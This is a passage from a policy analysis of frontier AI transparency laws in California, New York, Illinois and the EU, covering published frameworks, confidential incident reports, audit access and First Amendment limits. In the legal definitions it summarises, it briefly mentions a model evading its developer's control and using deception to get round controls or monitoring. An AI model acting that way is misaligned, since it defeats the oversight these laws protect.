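# Transparency duties for frontier AI developers: publishing safety data compared with rights of access

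## Publication duties, access rights and the people who use them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. Several governments now require frontier developers to let others learn how safe their models are, in two main ways. A publication duty requires the developer to publish specified safety information. An access right gives an outside party, such as a regulator or an auditor, the legal power to access information, systems or staff that the developer has not chosen to make available. A confidential report falls between the two, because the developer must send it to an authority that keeps it private or publishes only a summary.

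All of these rules respond to the gap between what developers know about their models and what outsiders know. A developer tests its models before release, watches them at work inside the company, and knows which safeguards failed and how often. A customer or a judge has the finished product and whatever the company wrote about it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from outside experts, gives two older examples of the damage such a gap can do. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, and paid in 1954 for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

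In those cases, companies hid knowledge they had, but with AI some of the knowledge does not exist yet. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, which draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals, lists influence over what research a firm carries out separately from control over who sees the results. A duty to publish test results has no effect if nobody ran the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand risks whose nature is still in dispute. Transparency rules may therefore need to produce knowledge that developers lack, as well as disclose what they know. Outsiders who can run experiments of their own choosing are better placed to produce that new knowledge.

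### The three forms compared

| | Publication duty | Confidential report | Access right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the information? | The developer, within topics that the law names | The developer, within topics that the law or the authority names | The outside party, within the scope that the law sets |
| Who receives it? | Everyone, rivals and attackers included | One authority, sometimes a few | Whoever holds the right |
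| Who can check it? | Anyone, but only against other public facts and the released model | The authority, by asking questions and comparing developers | The holder, against the model, the records and the staff |
| What can the recipient do with it? | Buy, invest, criticise, sue, campaign | Warn other agencies or investigate; seldom tell the public | Confirm or contradict the developer's claims; anything further depends on other powers |

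The top row shows why voluntary access differs from an access right. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside research groups would assess its internal models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo's staff may speak to. Apollo's staff will work inside the company for four months as embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work temporarily within a developer's premises or systems), but they will see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them.

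Publication raises the same issue of control. In October 2026 Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. A statute can settle such terms in advance, whereas in a contract they are negotiable and the developer can decline to sign.

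Published documents can be read by people who want to copy a product or get round a safeguard, so laws let developers redact, or remove, sensitive passages. Under California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, a developer may redact its published safety plan to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Sensitive detail can go into a confidential report instead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes public documents from the private periodic reports that developers owe under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice.

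If a report is confidential, though, the public has to trust the authority as well as the developer. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) complains that almost nobody knows the contents of a federal framework for evaluating frontier models. The group Protect Democracy had to file a records request and a lawsuit to obtain 132 pages about it.

### Plans and results

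A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. Safety performance data are measured results, such as evaluation scores, incident counts and results from tests of safeguards. The difference is like that between a hospital's hand-washing policy and its infection rate, and a patient choosing between hospitals would rather know the infection rate.

SB 53 requires developers to publish both plans and some information about results. The plan, called a framework, covers matters such as governance structures, mitigation processes and cybersecurity practices. With a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which the industry often calls a system card or model card, summarising the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. In the wording quoted by a law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier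 Model Disclosure Law* (2025), these are assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework. Saying that SB 53 makes companies publish their safety data overstates what the law requires, because the framework largely determines which results there will be to report, and a summary can, it seems, state a conclusion without the scores behind it.

### Who uses the information, and for what

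Safety information has an effect only when someone uses it to make a decision. Customers use it to decide whether to build on a model, and investors use it to decide whether to put money into the company behind it. Bommasani and colleagues list three uses for governments: designing policy, directing scarce enforcement resources, and doing due diligence when buying AI. Journalists and campaign groups decide which companies to press and on which issues, and they need information they can quote. Researchers decide which risks to study and whether a developer's findings hold up, so they need access to the model and permission to probe it. Companies' terms of service often forbid such work, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

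Courts usually become involved after harm has occurred, when they must decide whether the developer took reasonable care. They can order a company to hand over internal documents, which is a late form of access right. In the tobacco cases, litigation brought out the evidence decades after the companies had it, and under the 1998 settlement they faced payments estimated at $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that good documentation reduces responsible developers' legal exposure. If that is right, they have a selfish reason to keep records that others can later inspect.

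In an audit, an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or compliance, and must decide whether to vouch for what the developer says. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditor's job to a financial accounting firm's, but the comparison is still loose. In September 2026 California passed laws on who may sell AI audits and how independent the sellers must be, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that these laws do not require any developer to buy an audit.

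Regulators decide whether to open an investigation, seek a penalty or, where they have the power, hold back a release, and they may have to judge one model in a few weeks. Legislators decide whether the rules need to change, a question that covers a whole industry over several years.

How much auditors, researchers and regulators can learn about a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access they see only its inputs and outputs, while with white-box access they also see its internal computations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an unresolved dispute in which auditors ask for deeper access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy.

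### One test, three routes

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. It recruits people with little laboratory training, gives half the model and the other half only a search engine, and asks experts to score each group's plans. The group with the model scores somewhat higher.

Under a publication duty, the developer includes a paragraph in its transparency report stating that it ran the test, judged the added risk small, and released the model with safeguards. A journalist can compare the paragraph with a rival's, and a court can later hold the company to it. But no outside reader can tell whether the gap between the groups was small because the model had little relevant knowledge or because the participants had only an afternoon to learn how to use it. Publishing everything would create its own risk, since the most informative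 pages (the questions, and the answers that helped most) are also the most useful to an attacker. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that general details about a risk can be public, while specific details of a concrete vulnerability call for careful disclosure, with notice first to those who can fix it.

A developer can include the scores, the tasks and the worst transcripts in a confidential report. Officials can compare them with other developers' results, ask why a safeguard failed, and alert the agencies that deal with biological threats. Some of the information could reach officials much earlier. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that companies tell the public or trusted partners, before a large training run, how much biological sequence data the training data include and how capable they expect the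 model to be. Officials would still be relying on the developer's own account of tests it designed.

With a right of access, government specialists could run a different test, with the safeguards switched off, two weeks for the participants, and questions they wrote themselves. They could also read the records of the developer's trial and ask the staff who ran it why they dropped a task. A bill before the US Congress, the American AI Security Act, would put the National Security Agency (NSA) in roughly this position, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons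 or serious cyber threats.

Release would then generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations. A legislature could grant access without this power to act. An executive order of June 2026 provides for an even weaker framework, under which developers may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the bill with Mike Lawler, contends that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. He is arguing for his own bill, but his point about clearances is hard to dismiss for biological weapons. The public might learn very little from a government review.

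### From voluntary commitments to law

A law can combine publication with outside checks, an approach Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify". They argue that developers understand their own technology better than anyone, so the law should require them to disclose what they know. Others should then be able to validate the claims, through third-party assessment and through legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. Disclosure should often be public, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice a technology's harms, though for some purposes an agency or a certified auditor may be the right audience. One objection is that companies will publish a great deal and change nothing ("transparency washing"). Bommasani and colleagues reply that public disclosure lets government, the media and researchers enforce accountability together,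 and that somebody should plan beforehand how to analyse the material. Their reply relies heavily on these readers to act on what is published.

Publication duties of this kind began as promises to the Biden White House, in which developers undertook to publish reports on significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that Google nevertheless released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before information about its safety tests appeared, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1, though some read the promise as setting no deadline. In 2024 California's legislature passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and imposed a duty of reasonable care, with damages for breach, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He then convened an expert group, which published its report in June 2025. Within weeks, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener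 Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced a rewritten SB 53 that built on the report. The bill became law that September.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 both relies on companies to disclose evidence and empowers government to verify it. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch", which seems more accurate while audits remain optional. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Independent verification has also gained some support in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026 that the company had endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. According to Crowell & Moring's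 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government makes the scope and timing of any federal statute uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster, as they write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

There is little direct evidence on how these laws change developers' conduct. SB 53 is little more than a year old, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier firms in the United States, too few for a convincing comparison of regulated and unregulated developers. Economic theory can explain why a company might disclose, conceal or stop testing under a given rule, but measuring the size of the effect requires data. Experiments on auditing vary what auditors receive and check their verdicts against a known answer, which auditors don't have in a real audit. The strongest estimates of cause and effect come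 from randomised trials and natural experiments (studies of a rule change that affects only some parties) in other industries, but they concern restaurants or factories whose hazards inspectors already know how to measure. Studies of developers' documents establish what companies disclose but can seldom establish whether it is true. The most relevant evidence comes from the few cases in which outsiders have worked inside AI companies, but the companies largely set the terms.

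## What frontier AI laws make developers publish, and what access they grant

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that share most of their wording. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day but gives developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin annual audits. Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. The European Union's AI Act, which is older than the state laws, requires developers to publish very little about safety but gives officials wide powers to ask for documents and test models.

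All three state laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the safety duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer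 or user. A developer can therefore comply fully without publishing anything about discrimination or a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

### What the public can read

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities might become dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, and how it guards against theft of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs). New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these matters. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles"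 them. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk for a model or names a test that the developer must run.

A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine, but it can also rewrite the framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, and neither needs official approval. For example, a company that had promised to hold back models above a certain threshold could raise the threshold in March and publish its reasons in April.

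Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, state how far outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps they took under their frameworks. Illinois also calls for these summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about models more easily, which would also help anyone comparing companies' reports.

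A company must publish the transparency report only when it deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A company that trains a very capable model but keeps it for its own engineers need not publish one. Its framework must still describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but it sends the findings of its assessments of those risks to the state in confidence.

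Developers may redact any of these published documents on grounds that include trade secrets, security, public safety and compliance with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. None of the three state laws requires an official to check the redactions, and SB 53 does not entitle anyone to see the full text during those five years. The retention rule is most likely meant to preserve evidence for a lawsuit.

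The laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The prohibition gives a published summary more legal weight than a press release had before. But to enforce it, the attorney general needs a way to learn that a statement was false, and the published documents alone are unlikely to show that.

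### What goes to the state in confidence

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in Illinois to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to receive them, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

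By default, companies must submit summaries of their assessments every three months. In California, a company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York, the office must agree to a different schedule, and the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The duty covers summaries of "any assessment", so officials receive the company's own account of whichever assessments it chose to make.

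Every frontier developer, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents. The definition covers:

- unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

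If nobody was hurt, the theft of a model's weights would not by itself be a reportable incident under SB 53. The law's chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition that includes damage to property or loss of property, but the developer's duty to report depends on the narrower one.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a safety incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start once the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal finding doesn't extend the deadline. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer then reports to an appropriate authority, such as the police. A company operating in all three states will probably work to the 72-hour limit everywhere.

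The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short, plain statement of what happened. Members of the public can also file reports, but the agencies only have to review developers' reports.

The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The public will instead get annual reports of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. California's first report is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 1 January 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Because the country has so few frontier firms, an agency may have to remove a good deal of detail to keep readers from guessing which company it is describing.

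Officials may forward incident reports to other parts of government. New York's office may also forward internal-use summaries, which SB 53 does not list among the documents that Californian officials may share. All three laws also let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one. In New York, developers would still have to send the office copies of their federal reports.

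Employees are another source of information. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. A protected employee could reveal that a transparency report had left out a bad test result, which an outside reader would struggle to discover. The protection covers only a small group, and other staff have to rely on general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section.

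### How much more the states may ask for

SB 53 gives California officials no power to demand more than the documents it lists. They cannot use it to obtain the unredacted framework, the scores behind a summary, or the model. The attorney general could presumably seek such records through the courts in a lawsuit over a breach, but would first need grounds to sue.

New York's officials have slightly more discretion. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT may consider adding reporting or publication requirements by rule, such as requirements for information after an incident or for sending frameworks to the office. Such a rule could make companies write more reports, but DIGIT probably could not use the clause to inspect a model or interview staff, because it covers only reporting and publication.

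An earlier version of the RAISE Act went further, according to one law firm. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 as requiring an annual independent audit and giving state officials access to unredacted safety protocols. The replacement text, which she signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), repealed the earlier provisions and contains neither requirement. If that account of the December version is right, New York enacted two access rights and repealed them about three months later, before they took effect, in an amendment that moved the law closer to California's.

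New York also requires registration. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, contacts for officials and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed, and large developers will share the cost of running the scheme. Illinois has a similar requirement with annual renewal. In both states the statement must contain all the information the agency requires. That wording is loose, but the items the legislatures list identify the company and its owners, and none covers how its models perform.

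New York's oversight of frontier AI developers is still new. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* names Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, as DIGIT's first full-time hire. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The Paypers reports that the state has opened its registration portal and launched a centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital. The centre is meant to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The RAISE Act does not oblige developers to give the centre a model before release. Presumably, its staff can test what any customer can buy but will need the company's consent for anything more.

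### What an Illinois auditor may see

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of frontier developers. It did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as otherwise following the same core template as its two predecessors.

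Section 10 of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

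The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer may impose security protocols that require on-site reading and confidentiality, forbid copying, and restrict note-taking. An auditor could read the full risk assessment for a biological-weapons test and leave without notes, which would make it harder to write a detailed report or defend one later.

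The right covers "materials", and the act does not expressly mention running tests on a model or interviewing staff. An auditor might argue that both are reasonably necessary, and a developer might disagree. The answer depends largely on what the auditor has to decide, which is whether the developer has substantially complied with the section. In large part, that means whether the developer wrote a framework on the required topics, followed it, and published accurate summaries. Auditors must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but they do not have to decide whether the framework's thresholds are sensible or the model is safe to release. If a framework calls for a weak test and the developer runs it properly, an auditor could find full compliance.

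The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The public version must cover any material deviations from the law and the reasons for them, the auditor's method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

State officials get the same redacted copy. They may also ask for the report, but the act lets the developer redact that copy too. The act exempts any unredacted audit report or auditor's working papers "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might receive such papers, but no provision compels a developer to hand them over. The Illinois officials who can seek a penalty will therefore see only what the developer leaves in, although the auditor, a private firm that cannot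 impose one, will see the whole record.

California's laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, could raise the quality of voluntary audits, but they don't require any developer to open its records.

### The European Union's powers to ask and to test

The EU's AI Act (2024) covers many more companies than the American laws do. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 55 sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act sets no minimum revenue.

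The main document Article 53 requires a provider to publish is a summary of the content it used for training. This summary is meant to address copyright more than catastrophic risk. The provider must also write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. It must supply this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Companies that build on the model are entitled to separate information about its capabilities and limits. Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for these companies unless the model has systemic risk.

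Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. It doesn't require the provider to publish the evaluations. European customers who read about a model's biological-weapons tests may well be relying on a document required by Californian law.

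The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) details how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the act and must show compliance in another way.

A signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, a Model Report. The report covers the risk assessment, evaluations and safeguards, and gives the signatory's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It is much more detailed than the summary that an American state requires, but the public may never see it. Signatories commit to publishing summaries of the framework and the report only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk,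 and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

The code also defines incidents more broadly than the American states do. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day limit covers the theft of model weights even if no one is hurt, so a signatory would have to tell regulators in Brussels about a theft that fell outside the American definition.

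Articles 91 and 92 contain the access rights. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a provider has drawn up and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A scientific panel of independent experts, which advises the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make such a request on its behalf.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can request access through the model's API or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording appears broad enough to cover white-box access, though the act does not specify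 what a provider would have to supply. These evaluations are not a routine part of a release, so a company can put a new model on the market without waiting for officials to test it.

If officials find a serious problem, the Commission can ask a provider under Article 93 to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, so they will keep most of what they learn confidential.

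### Penalties

California's penalties are up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and a $3 million limit for later ones. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Failing to register in New York or Illinois costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. The Paypers reported that a New York spokesperson would not say how the state would use its enforcement powers against companies that fail to register.

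The main penalty clauses in all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model must still publish the basic report, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and report critical incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so. Such companies may be rare, because training at that scale is expensive. Outsiders also know least about them, since they don't have to publish a framework or a summary of their risk assessments.

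European fines can be much larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for breaching the underlying duties, refusing access to a model, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

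### Federal bills and the state laws

Under the American AI Security Act, the National Security Agency would review every covered model before release. This would be a stronger access right than any state has. It would also differ from the European powers, which do not put every covered model through a review.

A federal statute could also override these state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. Illinois will accept a federal rule as a substitute only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in SB 315. This condition protects the audit requirement against a weaker federal reporting rule, but not against a statute that overrides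 state law outright.

### Where the laws grant no access

In the table, a dash marks a right or duty that the law does not create.

| Law | Publication | Confidential reports | Access by authorities | Access by auditors | Access by researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework; transparency report | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | – | – | – |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Framework; transparency report | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | – | – | – |
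| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Framework; transparency report; redacted audit report | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | – | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | – |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; summaries of framework and Model Report where necessary | Framework; Model Report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Documents on request; evaluation of the model | – | – |

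The column for authorities is empty for every American state. Officials there will receive documents regularly, but these acts give them no right to check the documents against the underlying records. New York can require more documents by rule, and Illinois can read an auditor's redacted conclusions. State attorneys general may have general powers to subpoena a company they suspect of breaking the law, but they would first need a reason for suspicion, such as a whistleblower's report or an incident that became public.

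Only Illinois gives auditors a statutory right of access, and they cannot begin until 2028. The experts whom the AI Office may appoint for an evaluation do similar work to auditors, but they act on the Office's behalf and have no standing right of access. The rows for SB 813 and AB 1405 contain only dashes because they regulate only the sellers of audits.

No law in the table gives independent researchers access, and the three state frontier acts do not include the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. The absence of a right of access is more striking in the EU, which already grants one in another field. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study the risks these services pose to society. A researcher who wants comparable data from a frontier model developer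 has to ask the company.

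## Constitutional and trade-secret limits on each form

The US Constitution limits how much further American legislatures can go, and the limits differ for publication and access. Requiring a company to publish something compels it to speak, which raises a First Amendment question, while letting officials inspect its records authorises a search, which raises a Fourth Amendment question. Either kind of law may also expose trade secrets, which the Fifth Amendment protects as private property.

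### Publication as compelled speech

Courts apply one of three tests to laws that compel speech, and a law's chances depend heavily on which one the judge picks. The most lenient, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), lets a state require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and is not unduly burdensome. In that case, Ohio had disciplined a lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe litigation costs. The Supreme Court agreed that the state could require the fuller statement. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that most disclosure laws survive this test.

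The intermediate test, named after the *Central Hudson* case, also covers commercial speech. The state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than that interest requires. If the speech is not commercial, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws pass. It requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the test because abortion was a controversial topic.

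Lower courts have since struggled to decide how much controversy rules out the lenient test. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning about carrying mobile phones in a pocket, despite disagreement about the danger of the radiation. Courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risk from AI, so courts would probably not apply the lenient test to a state law requiring developers to warn customers about it.

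*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a reporting duty closer to those in the frontier laws. California required social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content in categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The trial court allowed this under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and reversed, because it thought the reports made companies state their views on contested political subjects. The provisions it blocked included counts of flagged posts in each category, so a duty to report numbers may also be open to challenge if the numbers depend on a disputed definition.

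The panel suggested, however, that a state could require a platform to publish its existing moderation policies. A safety framework is arguably such a policy, since the developer writes it and chooses its own thresholds. But the state laws define catastrophic risk and prescribe the topics a framework must cover, so a challenger could cite the same case.

Keeping a report confidential does not remove the First Amendment problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks they posed to children. Perault stresses in *AI Model Facts* that the court applied the First Amendment even to disclosures that companies would make only to the government. California might distinguish that case by arguing that deciding which content harms children involves judging other people's speech, while deciding whether a model helps someone make a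 nerve agent mostly does not.

### xAI's suit over training data

The first major test for AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires generative AI developers to publish high-level summaries of the datasets they used. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* records that xAI sued on 29 December 2025, claiming that the law compelled speech, took its property and was too vague.

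California had not enforced its AI training data law against xAI, but it had declined to rule out doing so. That was enough to let the company sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer that objects to SB 53 could probably also sue before being fined.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, because they helped the public compare models on the market. xAI cited a Senate analysis to argue that the law's real purpose was to root out bias. Bernal replied that the passage it cited came from a supporter's testimony and that nothing in the statute required disclosures about bias.

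Bernal applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only against misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than necessary, and warned that xAI might still win its First Amendment claim. The company's trade-secret claim lacked detail. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

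A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of the company and cited their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate. The panel had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes, and a win for California would only keep the law in force while the suit continues.

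### Facts about a company and forecasts

The climate ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is probably the best available guide to how the Ninth Circuit would treat safety data. One California law required companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations, the energy they buy, and their suppliers and customers. A second required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the court treated each duty.

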